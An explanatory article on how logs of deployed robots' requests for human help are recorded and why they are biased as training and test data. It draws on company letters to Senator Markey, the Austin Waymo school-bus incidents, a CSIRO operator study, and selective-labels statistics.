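# Learning from the help requests of deployed robots: escalation logs, selection bias and learning to defer

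## What is a human-escalation log?

A human-escalation log is a record of a robot's escalations. An *escalation* is any case that passes from a robot to a person, whether the robot asked for help or the person stepped in. Driverless taxis, self-driving trucks and sidewalk delivery robots now do most of their work without a person at the controls, but the companies that run them keep staff on duty for situations the software cannot handle or handles badly. The person who takes over a case or gives advice is the *operator*, who often works in another city or country, and the operator's action or advice is the *intervention*. The log records what the robot sensed, what triggered the escalation, what the operator did and what happened next. Companies use these logs to investigate crashes and check operators' work, and engineers can also train robots on them.

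Much of what the public knows about these records comes from one exchange of letters. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven US autonomous-vehicle companies 14 questions about remote help. Interiano (2026) replied for the truck developer Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and executives of May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox had replied by late March. Motional's reply describes a robotaxi's request for help from beginning to end.

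A Motional car comes to a pickup area with unusual traffic controls. The software detects the unusual scene, stops the car safely and sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with some context and a proposed plan. An agent there, using the car's exterior cameras and sensors, approves the plan or suggests another, such as making two lane changes in a row to pass the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear. The software checks the surroundings again as the car is about to move. If something is in the path, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent advised. If remote advice can't resolve the problem, Motional may send someone out to the car. The company logs the interaction and keeps the record for as long as its data retention policy provides.

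### Policy, label, confidence

The car's *policy* is the part of its software that turned the scene into a stop and a plan. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Engineers train the network on examples, and the mix of situations in those examples is the *training distribution*. A policy tends to be reliable in situations that were common in training and less reliable in rare ones, which probably include a pickup lane with improvised traffic control.

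A *label* is the answer that goes with an example. When the agent in Las Vegas replaces the car's plan with two lane changes, the sensor readings are the example and the agent's plan is the label. A training procedure can then adjust the policy until it produces that plan from those readings. Training a policy to reproduce what people did is called *imitation learning*. An approval is a weaker label, because it marks the car's plan as acceptable but doesn't show whether the agent would have come up with a better one.

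*Confidence* is the robot's numerical estimate of its own reliability. A *confidence trigger* is a rule that makes the robot request help when its confidence falls below a threshold. If the company sets the threshold at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a car whose confidence drops to 0.62 calls for help. The estimate comes from the same sort of software that drives the car, and it can also be wrong. If the car misreads the scene at a confidence of 0.95, it makes a *confident error* and doesn't request help.

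### Who calls for help

Help is *robot-gated* when the robot's software determines that a person is needed, and *human-gated* when a person watching the robot makes that decision. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, runs a robot-gated system. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, and none of them watches a car continuously. Tesla's operators work from a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will, though riders as well as cars can add requests to the queue. The clearest example of human-gated help is an older arrangement in which a test driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car is about to do something unsafe.

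A robot-gated log can include requests from moments when the robot was confident. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, the car contacts an agent in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if the software could confidently proceed. Some requests are for a path around an obstacle, while others have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the cabin is empty or clean. The software also resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered. A count of Waymo's requests would therefore overstate how often its cars were stuck, and most of the entries would have no label, which is itself a missing-data problem.

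### What a useful record holds

To use a help request for training, an engineer has to be able to reconstruct the moment it was made. This requires the sensor history from at least several seconds before the request, because a single image of a blocked lane doesn't show whether the van in it has just begun to pull out. It also requires the software version, because a request is evidence about the driving policy in use at the time, which may since have been replaced. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and the company puts that share at about 6% now that its cars are better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

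The record should include what triggered the request, since a policy should learn different things from a cabin check and a blocked lane. It should also include the action the robot proposed. Without it, nobody can tell whether the operator corrected the robot or agreed with it, and a policy has most to learn from corrections. The record should contain the operator's full answer and whether the vehicle acted on it, because all seven companies maintain that their software can refuse unsafe advice. The form of the answer depends on the operator's tools. A Motional agent approves or redraws a path. Such route advice can teach a policy where to go but little about how to steer. A Tesla operator can also nudge the car a short way forward or back, reboot its systems, change the destination and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

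A log needs a separate field for delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, puts the companies' average one-way network delays between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. The agent takes much longer than that to look and respond, so the whole exchange at Waymo takes seconds. In three seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres. The agent's answer fits the scene the agent saw, so training that pairs it with the scene at the moment of execution may teach the wrong response. The last field is the outcome, which matters because operators make mistakes. For example, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

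### What the seven companies keep, and what for

Markey had asked each company how it logs, audits and reviews remote help. The answers vary a good deal in detail.

| Company | What it records | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session from the moment a specialist opens the tool, linked to that person's user ID | Product enhancements, changes to internal policies, safety analysis after a crash |
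| May Mobility | Agents' proposals, in the vehicle log; screen recordings of shifts | Reviews of individual events, operational improvement, training, incident assessment |
| Motional | Remote interactions | Audit, safety analysis, possible training data |
| Nuro | Remote interactions, in detail | Safety analysis, continuous improvement |
| Tesla | All remote actions | Weekly audits of selected sessions, review of failures and crashes |
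| Waymo | Every interaction between agent and vehicle | Regular audits |
| Zoox | All operator inputs | Further review or audit where necessary |

Some of these logs would need more data before anyone could learn driving from them. Aurora's recording starts when the specialist opens the tool, which is after the truck has sent its trigger, so data from the seconds before the request would have to come from the truck itself. May Mobility streams raw data to its agents but does not keep it after the session ends. Tesla says its stored vehicle data is inaccessible except in the case of a safety-critical event, a user's consent or a legal requirement. Read strictly, this would rule out many routine sessions.

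Keeping a log for audit also differs from training on it. An auditor checking whether an operator followed procedure may need only one well-kept record, while imitation learning needs many, each with the robot's view and the operator's answer matched in time. Of the seven companies, only Motional connected its log to the training of the driving software. It wrote that path plans reviewed by people, combined with data from the car, "can become high-confidence training data", with the aim of reducing the need for help and spreading the lesson across the fleet. This describes only a possibility, and Motional did not say how much such data it has used or to what effect. Aurora's "product enhancements" could mean a retrained policy or a better screen for the specialist. Elsewhere, the letters describe training people rather than software. May Mobility turns sessions that an agent could have handled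 better into simulations for staff, and Waymo's agents practise on playbacks of real events.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven declined to answer. Interiano replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility objected that the numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo has counts by city and time of day but regards them as trade secrets, and Tesla skipped the question. Markey's office took the refusals as a sign that the industry is hiding how autonomous its cars really are. Axios, in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, reported that Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is working on legislation. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material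 to its system's performance, given how many the software resolves alone. That is a reasonable objection to the raw number, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions in which a person changed the plan, and the objection doesn't apply there because that proportion would separate real dependence from idle queries.

Motional's drop from 90% to 6% does not show how much the number of obstacle requests fell, because both figures are shares of all requests. Suppose a stretch of driving produced 90 requests about obstacles and 10 about everything else in 2022. If the other requests stayed at 10, obstacle requests must have fallen to fewer than one for their share to reach 6%. But the share would also be 6% if obstacle requests had stayed at 90 and the rest had risen to 1,410. The first explanation is much more likely, given the improvements Motional describes, but the percentages alone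 cannot establish it.

### Delivery robots

Companies that run sidewalk robots have published more figures. Woowa Brothers, which operates the Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, has run robots from a store in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. The Korea Times reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026) that the fleet has grown from four robots to more than 20 and that interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. The 99.2% in the headline is a share of distance, so the number of trips that needed help can't be calculated from it. The robots drive a little over 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, which leaves about 56 kilometres under human intervention. If a typical intervention covered 20 metres, there would be about 2,800 interventions a month; if it covered 200 metres, there would be about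 280.

Baemin also changed its gating. At first, one operator watched two or three robots continuously. Now the system assigns an operator a task only when a robot needs help, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots. Part of the fall in interventions may therefore come from the change in who calls for them. Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics lab, says data from daily deliveries let Woowa automate decisions that people used to make. His account comes close to describing learning from interventions, but he did not specify which data the company used or how.

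Serve Robotics, a San Francisco company, has more than 2,000 delivery robots in US cities. Supervisors monitor deliveries remotely and step in when a robot meets a complex obstacle or a safety problem, so the help is at least partly human-gated. *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a translated Reuters report on Boursorama, covers the launch of a navigation model that draws on the fleet's delivery data. Serve says the model cut human interventions by a third and raised speed by more than half in crowded surroundings. The delivery data presumably includes a lot of ordinary driving, and Serve gave Reuters no indication of how much the interventions contributed.

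### What the public can see

California's disengagement reports have been the closest thing to a public escalation log. From 2014, the state required companies with testing permits to report annually each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The most recent batch, which the California DMV announced in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The state counted an event as a disengagement only if the autonomous mode was deactivated. Remote advice leaves that mode on, so the Motional car at the pickup area would not have appeared in the reports. Companies also did not have to report disengagements of cars operating under a deployment permit, which a commercial robotaxi service needs. The DMV cautions that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

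California has now dropped them. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement rules on April 28, some effective immediately and others over the coming months. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must report system failures in which a test driver had to take over. For vehicles under testing permits, they must also report hard braking on faster roads, with the location and the type of object that triggered it. They must report each "vehicle immobilization" too, for deployed cars as well as test cars. That report must include the speed limit, how many minutes the vehicle stood still, what the company tried before someone drove it away, and whether it blocked an emergency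 vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.

Those fields resemble an escalation log's, but the definition of an immobilization is narrow. The car must stop in an active traffic lane and be unable to continue driving itself, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Federal crash reports are also public. In its reply, Zoox points out that these would mention any part its operators played, but they cover only crashes. If a robotaxi stops in an active lane for four minutes, receives an approved plan and drives off under its own software, the stop will appear in the company's log but not in California's immobilization data.

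## How does such a log differ from a curated dataset?

Waymo and the school district in Austin, Texas, have together collected data on school buses with their lights in various patterns, according to a company statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. If someone on the bus works the light switch during collection, the engineers know whether the lights were on without looking at a picture. Such data can form a *curated dataset*, a set of examples that people have chosen by a known procedure and labelled under controlled conditions. Waymo's cars also send questions about school buses to remote agents during ordinary trips, and the agents' answers go into the escalation log. A training program could use either source, since both pair an image with an answer, but the answers are produced very differently.

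| | Curated dataset | Escalation log |
|---|---|---|
| What the label is | The answer to the question the network should learn | Whatever the operator had to send to get the robot moving |
| Who gives it | Annotators who follow one written guide, sometimes several per example | The one operator who took the case |
| Conditions | Recorded data, with replay and time to look | Live video, with network delay and a robot waiting |
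| Checks | Second opinions, or a truth known from how the scene was set up | Audits of some sessions, and any evidence that turns up later |

Curated labels also contain mistakes. But a curator can estimate how many by having other people relabel a sample, whereas usually nobody rechecks an operator's answer once the robot has driven off.

### Answers that are not actions

Many operators' answers, like the route advice from Motional's agents, leave the robot to work out most of the action. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The agent supplied a destination, and the car's software worked out the steering and braking. If an engineer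 used that steering as an example of human driving, they would be training the car's driving policy on its own output.

A waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to, has the same gap. If an operator places one beyond a snowbank, the robot can pass on the left or the right, and the log doesn't show which side the operator intended. A yes-or-no answer settles only one fact, and the software still decides how to drive.

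Remote driving comes closest to a full action label, because it supplies steering and speed at every moment. But it also includes the operator's hesitations and the effects of video delay. A policy that copied the speeds of Tesla's operators would learn the company's 10-mile-per-hour cap on remote driving, which is a poor guide to how fast the car could have driven on that street.

### The school bus in Austin

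At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The weather was clear and the road dry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next, based partly on video.

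An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

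Suppose an engineer stores that "No" as the truth. The training set now has a picture of a bus with strobing red lights and extended stop arms, labelled as a bus without active signals. A false label does the most damage when the network already assigned a high probability to the correct answer. In the usual training method for yes-or-no questions, the correction is proportional to the gap between the network's probability and the label, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. If the network's probability of active signals was 0.7, a correct label would push it up with a strength of 0.3, while the false one pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. At 0.95, the false label pushes 19 times as hard as the correct one would have.

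The car had correctly stopped before it called for help. A policy trained to drive on from that scene would unlearn the stop. The surrounding traffic would not have been a reliable check either, since five human drivers passed the same bus.

The question is also ambiguous. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, so "No" could deny either part or mean that the agent saw no lights. The NTSB gives no reason for the answer. A network would make different mistakes depending on whether it learned "this is not a school bus" or "these lights are off".

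An engineer can avoid this by storing the answer as an event, recording that an agent replied "No" to this question at this time. The label, a separate field for the true state of the signals, stays empty until there is evidence to fill it. In Austin there was plenty of evidence, starting with the car's own cameras, which should have had a close view of the stop arms seconds after the answer. The buses also carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Fox 7 Austin reports that software picks out likely violations, a contractor's staff filter the footage, and the school district's police then decide whether to mail the vehicle's owner a citation. The district counts the January 12 incident as a violation. An engineer could then set the label to "yes" and keep the agent's "No" in its own field, to help measure how often operators err.

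However, corrections of this kind reveal only one type of error. The bus cameras catch cars that pass when they should have waited. If an agent wrongly answers "Yes" about a bus with its lights off, the car waits unnecessarily and nobody sends a citation.

Agents can also be accurate overall but unreliable when they answer "No", which can send a car past children. Suppose cars send this question about 1,000 buses, of which 900 have active signals. Agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of those 900 and correctly answer "No" for 95% of the other 100. They are right 97.7% of the time, but 18 of their 113 "No" answers, or about one in six, are wrong.

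The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. The board has since added an Austin incident of March 25 to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began examining whether a software fix from the previous autumn had worked, because most of the known school-bus incidents came after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. The software fix dealt with a fault in the car's own decisions, so it would not have prevented a wrong answer from Michigan.

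### One robot, 27 operators

The Austin entry holds only one agent's answer, so a reader cannot tell whether a colleague would have agreed. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), a study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared what different people do when they see the same robot in the same trouble. The 27 participants, all staff or doctoral students, included 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five with substantial experience of the simulator or of AI and robotics.

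Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could help it once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers had recorded the robot's run in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they stepped in. The session then ended, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered with that help. They had built a failure into each tunnel, and they measured the timing of the help relative to the moment the robot had been stuck there for 10 seconds.

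Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. People with more experience gave the robot time to free itself, and one of them said after a run that the robot would probably have corrected its own course if they had been more patient. The start time of a logged intervention therefore depends partly on the operator's patience. An engineer who treats it as the time the robot failed would place the failure too early for some operators and about right for others.

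The quality of the help varied. Most people put the waypoint close to the robot. The experienced group pointed it away from the trouble, but novices and intermediates often misaligned it and caused detours. In one tunnel they directed the robot into the narrow passage that was the problem. The robot covered significantly more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone, but the difference was not significant after help from novices. In the third tunnel the robot did better without help. Its one serious mistake there came late, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed and corrected it.

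Operators' own confidence was a poor guide to which labels were good. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, the experienced group 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Weighting each label by confidence would have given the most weight to labels from novices, whose help did the least good.

Five experienced people are a small group, and a single waypoint in a simulator is a narrow test. Companies also train their agents, so a professional team probably varies less than a mix of novices and specialists. But Jiang and colleagues could see the disagreement only because they showed the same scene to 27 people, whereas each scene in a log was seen by only one person.

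### Delay, blocked views and haste

Skilled operators also give wrong answers when conditions are poor. Even a correct answer can be out of date by the time it reaches the car. For example, an agent may answer that a slowing bus has only its amber lights on, but the red ones are flashing when the answer arrives. An engineer can correct this error if the log identifies the frame the agent saw, but not if it records only when the answer arrived.

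Camera images can also be incomplete. On East Oltorf Street, a turn lane and a traffic lane lay between the Waymo and the bus, and a car in either could have briefly hidden the stop arms, though the NTSB has not said that this happened. A frozen image can show a flashing light as off. The robot's own sensors may also detect something the operator cannot see. Suppose a delivery robot's laser scanner detects a low black post at night that is invisible in the video. The operator reports a clear path, and the log pairs "clear" with a scan that contains the post.

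Agents also make errors because they have to answer quickly. An annotator who is unsure about a recorded clip can replay it or leave it for a colleague, but an agent who waits for a better view keeps a car standing in traffic, and other requests may be waiting. If the screen offers only "yes" and "no", an agent who can't tell has to guess. A company that records how long each answer took could check whether the quick ones are wrong more often.

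The cause of an error determines whether a second opinion can remove it. If three reviewers each independently make a mistake 5% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 0.7% of cases. But if a van hid the stop arm from the camera, all three will look at the same picture and probably make the same mistake. The correction then has to come from another source, such as a later frame or the camera on the bus.

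### A thousand frames, one case

A log contains fewer independent examples than frames, because robots record many frames per second. A delivery robot that waits 100 seconds in front of a building-site fence, with a camera running at 10 frames per second, records 1,000 pictures of the same fence in the same light. The operator's single answer applies to all of them, so if it is wrong, the log gains 1,000 wrong labels.

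Statisticians who work with surveys have a formula for this. Take an episode of *m* frames in which any two frames have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they carry the same information. The episode is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With 1,000 frames and a correlation of 0.9, that comes to 1.1. More frames barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. In real driving the correlation fades as the scene changes, so a minute of remote driving through a market is worth more than a minute in front of a fence.

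Ignoring the correlation makes test results look far more precise than they are. Suppose a log holds 50 episodes of 200 frames each, and a network gives the right answer on 90% of the 10,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. If the correlation between frames within an episode is 0.9, the 10,000 frames provide only as much information as about 56 independent examples, and the margin is about 8 points.

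How engineers divide the data matters just as much. If they shuffle all the frames and set aside a tenth for testing, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set. Some of the Austin frames would end up in the test set with the false "No" label, and a network that had learned the mistake would be scored as correct for repeating it. Engineers can avoid this overlap by setting aside whole episodes, or better still whole locations, because five robots stopped by the same fence on the same day produce five episodes of the same obstacle. Curated datasets drawn from video have the same weakness, but a curator can take just one frame per scene.

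Interventions by the same person are also correlated. The CSIRO study has 108 interventions, four from each of 27 participants, and a cautious person is likely to be cautious in all four tunnels. The study's test of whether expertise affects timing counts each intervention as if it came from a different person. This gives the test 96 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left to estimate the noise, while counting people would give it 24. The evidence that expertise matters is therefore probably weaker than the published significance levels suggest.

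### Changes in software, staff and instructions

Unlike a curated dataset, which can stay fixed once finished, a log keeps growing while the company changes the robot and how its operators work. Waymo's school-bus recall shows how quickly a robot's behaviour can change. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault appeared with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on September 22. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17.

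For those 12 days in November, the fleet ran a mixture of old and new software. Two cars could meet the same bus on the same morning and behave differently, and an engineer could explain the difference only by looking up each car's software version. An operator's answer about whether a bus had its lights on stays valid under any version, but an instruction to wait that compensated for the August release moving off too early may no longer be useful.

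Changes on the human side are harder to see. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays at stopped school buses and what criteria the car or the agent uses to decide that it may proceed. It also asked for the date of every change of approach, an account of how Waymo changes the agents' interface, and video of any remote assistance in the incidents. An engineer who wants to train on old answers needs much the same information. If a company starts telling its agents to answer "yes" whenever they are in doubt, the new labels will differ from the old ones even though the buses look the same.

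Staff turnover can have a similar effect. Judging by the CSIRO results, novices would probably intervene earlier than the experienced team they replaced, and an analyst who looked only at the log might conclude that the robot had got worse. A rule for handing cases to people can also go out of date when the operators it was fitted to are replaced.

### What curated sets lack

People can stage only the scenes they think of, and the fault behind Waymo's recall would have been hard to think of. The cars slowed or stopped for the school bus, but while they waited, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. A perfectly labelled set of bus pictures, with lights on and lights off, would not have exposed this error, because it occurred after the car had begun to yield. Waymo found the first incident through field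 monitoring, and its engineers traced the cause in October 2025 while investigating a rise in such events. This monitoring covered the cars' driving in general, not only their remote sessions, but the sessions come from the same streets and the same software.

Logged labels also come from the conditions in which the robot has to work, including dirty lenses, low sun and drivers who ignore stop arms. A large fleet also records rare situations. If something happens once in a million miles, a test crew driving 1,000 miles a week will meet it about once in 19 years on average, while a fleet driving two million miles a week will meet it about twice a week. When a robot asks for help in such a situation, the operator's answer may be wrong, but reviewers can later study the recording without hurry, including the seconds after the answer. They can then label a scene that nobody would have staged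 as carefully as any in a curated set.

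## Which cases reach the log, and which never do?

Reviewers can only relabel scenes that someone recorded and kept. After a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, the school district in Austin reviewed video from its own bus cameras and found that Waymo cars had been passing its stopped buses too, since the first week of classes in August 2025. The district's bus drivers had not reported it, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, 2026 (Education Week, 2026).

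The Waymo car on East Oltorf Street requested help before it passed a bus and received the wrong answer, "No". Waymo has not said publicly how many of the other cars that passed buses also requested help. But a car whose software had determined that it was blocking the bus and should clear the road had no reason to request help, so it would have driven on without adding an entry to the escalation log.

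### From the street to the log

A case can drop out at five points before an engineer can learn from it. In a robot-gated system, the first is the trigger, which removes every case in which the robot was confident. The robot handled most of those cases well, so the trigger saves operators a lot of work. But it also removes the confident errors, such as a delivery robot rolling into fresh concrete that it took for dry pavement.

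A person who watches the robot can catch some of what the trigger misses. Waymo and Tesla have no remote operators who do this, but a confident error can still reach an operator, for instance when a Tesla rider calls for help or a Waymo car has a collision. Where someone does watch, the log omits whatever that person overlooks or decides to let pass. In the CSIRO tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues found that novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stalled, was close to an obstacle or was returning to areas it had already covered.

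After a robot asks for help, an operator has to be free to answer. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Delays in answering some requests added to the traffic jams.

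A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If 300 a minute arrive, 900 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car will wait more than four minutes for an answer. By then, that car may have moved on by itself. Answers are therefore scarcest on days when the streets are least like the training data. Agents who are free may not be able to help, because Waymo sends each request only to someone certified for that type of question. Zoox can respond to a shortage of operators by making fewer robotaxis available, in which case some encounters never happen.

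A robot may also resolve its own request before anyone answers, as Waymo's cars do with the vast majority of theirs. The car may resolve it wrongly, and there is no human answer to correct it. Suppose cars make 1,000 requests and resolve 900 of them alone, with an error rate of 3%. That leaves 27 errors uncorrected by an operator. If the cars' plans would have been wrong in 20% of the 100 answered requests, that group contains only 20 errors, fewer than the unanswered group despite its much higher error rate.

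Storage is the last filter. May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data that its agents saw, and it permanently deletes its logs when their retention periods end. Deletion matters most for errors that are discovered late. Austin's school district, for example, found the first violations weeks or more after they happened. Audits don't necessarily fill the gap. Tesla told Senator Markey that it checks its operators through random audits of help-request cases. Those audits can't find cases in which nobody asked for help.

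### The escalation probability

The *escalation probability*, written p(x), is the chance that a case with features x becomes an escalation. The features are whatever the robot recorded about the case, such as the images, the location and its own confidence. Statisticians call p(x) the propensity. If the robot asks for help with probability r(x), and a watching person steps in with probability h(x) when the robot has not asked, then

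p(x) = r(x) + (1 − r(x)) h(x)

The remaining filters further reduce the number of usable examples. Suppose a type of scene has p(x) = 0.4, an operator is free in time in 90% of the escalated cases, the robot is still waiting for the answer in 30% of those, and the company keeps a complete record of 95% of the answers. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.10, so about one such scene in ten becomes an example with a human answer.

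An engineer can often cope with a small p(x), because a few logged cases can stand in for the many that look like them. If p(x) is zero, the log has no cases that can stand in for the missing ones. The *overlap* condition rules this out by requiring p(x) to be above zero for every kind of case the robot meets.

A strict confidence trigger violates overlap by design. Let c(x) be the robot's confidence and set the threshold at 0.8, so that r(x) is 1 when c(x) is below 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If nobody is watching, h(x) is also 0, so p(x) is 0 whenever c(x) is 0.8 or more. Running more trips doesn't help, because none of these confident cases will be added to the log.

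Raising the threshold to 0.9 would add the cases between 0.8 and 0.9 to the log and give operators more work, but everything above 0.9 would still be missing. A company that wants overlap also has to send people some cases in which the robot is confident, for example by picking them at random for a later check.

### Ten thousand encounters

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has 10,000 encounters in a month. In 500 of them, the robot's confidence is below the threshold, so the case goes to an operator. The robot's own answer would have been wrong in 150 of these (30%). In the other 9,500 encounters, the robots are confident and don't request help, but they are wrong in 95 (1%).

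An engineer who has only the log sees 500 cases and 150 errors, an error rate of 30%. The true rate is 245 errors in 10,000 encounters, or 2.45%. The log makes the robots look about twelve times as error-prone as they are, but it also omits 95 of the 245 errors, or 39%.

The missing 39% of errors also did more damage. If the operators answered correctly, they stopped all 150 logged errors before the robots acted on them, but the robots acted on all 95 confident errors. The log therefore contains none of the errors that affected people on the pavement.

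Nothing in the log reveals that the confident error rate is 1%. The engineer would see the same 500 cases and the same 30% if it were much lower or much higher:

| Error rate in the 9,500 confident cases | Errors in all 10,000 | True error rate | Share of errors missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 169 | 1.69% | 11% |
| 1% | 245 | 2.45% | 39% |
| 5% | 625 | 6.25% | 76% |

The distinction matters to anyone who uses the log to judge whether the robots are improving. If engineers trained the policy on the 500 answers until it got every such case right, the 30% would fall to zero, but the robots could still make 95 errors a month.

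### Selective labels

Researchers encountered this problem in courts and hospitals before robots. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes data in which a human decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. In its bail example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and anyone can find out whether the defendant would have returned to court only if the judge releases them. A model that predicts who will return can therefore be checked only against defendants whom judges released.

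When a robot acts alone, its action has consequences, but nobody provides the correct answer. If it escalates instead, the operator provides an answer, but nobody learns what the robot's own plan would have done. The 30% in the example is therefore a judgement that someone has to make by comparing the robot's plan with the operator's answer, and some of the 150 plans might have worked.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the effect on training in symbols. Let Y be the outcome to predict, here whether the robot's answer is wrong, and let D = 1 mean that someone escalated the case. A company wants P(Y | X), the chance of an error given the recorded features X. A network trained on the log learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of an error given those features *and* that the case was escalated. The log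 has no examples of cases where the robot was confident, so the network can only extrapolate to them from the escalated ones.

They argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the decision-maker is usually trying to predict the outcome. For example, a defendant arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, so a model would have no outcomes for such people. A confidence trigger works the same way, because the robot estimates whether it is about to make an error, and that estimate determines whether anyone checks.

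Where experts almost always make the same decision about a type of case, the researchers propose using that decision as the label. They tried this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county could see whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a call worker had sent the case for investigation. The added labels made little difference on the real data. In a partly synthetic version, a model trained only on the observed outcomes had a serious weakness, which showed up only when the researchers added the confidently rejected calls to the test.

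Applying the proposal to robots would be risky because it relies on the judgement of knowledgeable people, whereas in a robot-gated system the robot alone decides that a confident case needs no help. If an engineer accepted the robots' answers as labels in all 9,500 confident encounters, 95 of the labels would be wrong.

Testing has the same weakness as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, identifies the core problem as evaluation data that come from the decision system one wants to improve. If an engineer tests a new policy on a held-out tenth of the log, every test case will be one where the old policy had low confidence. The new policy could get all of these cases right and still be worse than the old one on the cases that never reached the log.

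### Reasons the log doesn't contain

Besides overlap, an engineer would want the data to be *missing at random*, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, escalation is unrelated to whether the robot was wrong. Despite the name, the selection can be extremely lopsided, as long as the log contains whatever caused the imbalance. A trigger that uses only the stored confidence score meets this condition but fails on overlap.

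Data are *missing not at random* if escalation still depends on whether the robot is wrong, even among cases with the same recorded features. This happens when operators act on information that the company doesn't keep. Suppose a delivery robot's operator can hear the street, but the log stores only images. In 1,000 crossings that look the same in the log, the robot is wrong to cross in 100 because an ambulance is coming. The operator hears the siren and steps in for 80 of those 100, and for 90 of the 900 harmless crossings.

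The log now has 170 of these crossings, and the robot was wrong in 80 of them, or 47%. It was wrong in 20 of the 830 it handled alone, or 2.4%, so its true error rate across all 1,000 is 10%. Overlap holds, since p(x) is 0.17 for every crossing. The usual correction gives more weight to types of case that rarely enter the log, but these crossings all look alike, so they get equal weight and the estimate stays at 47%.

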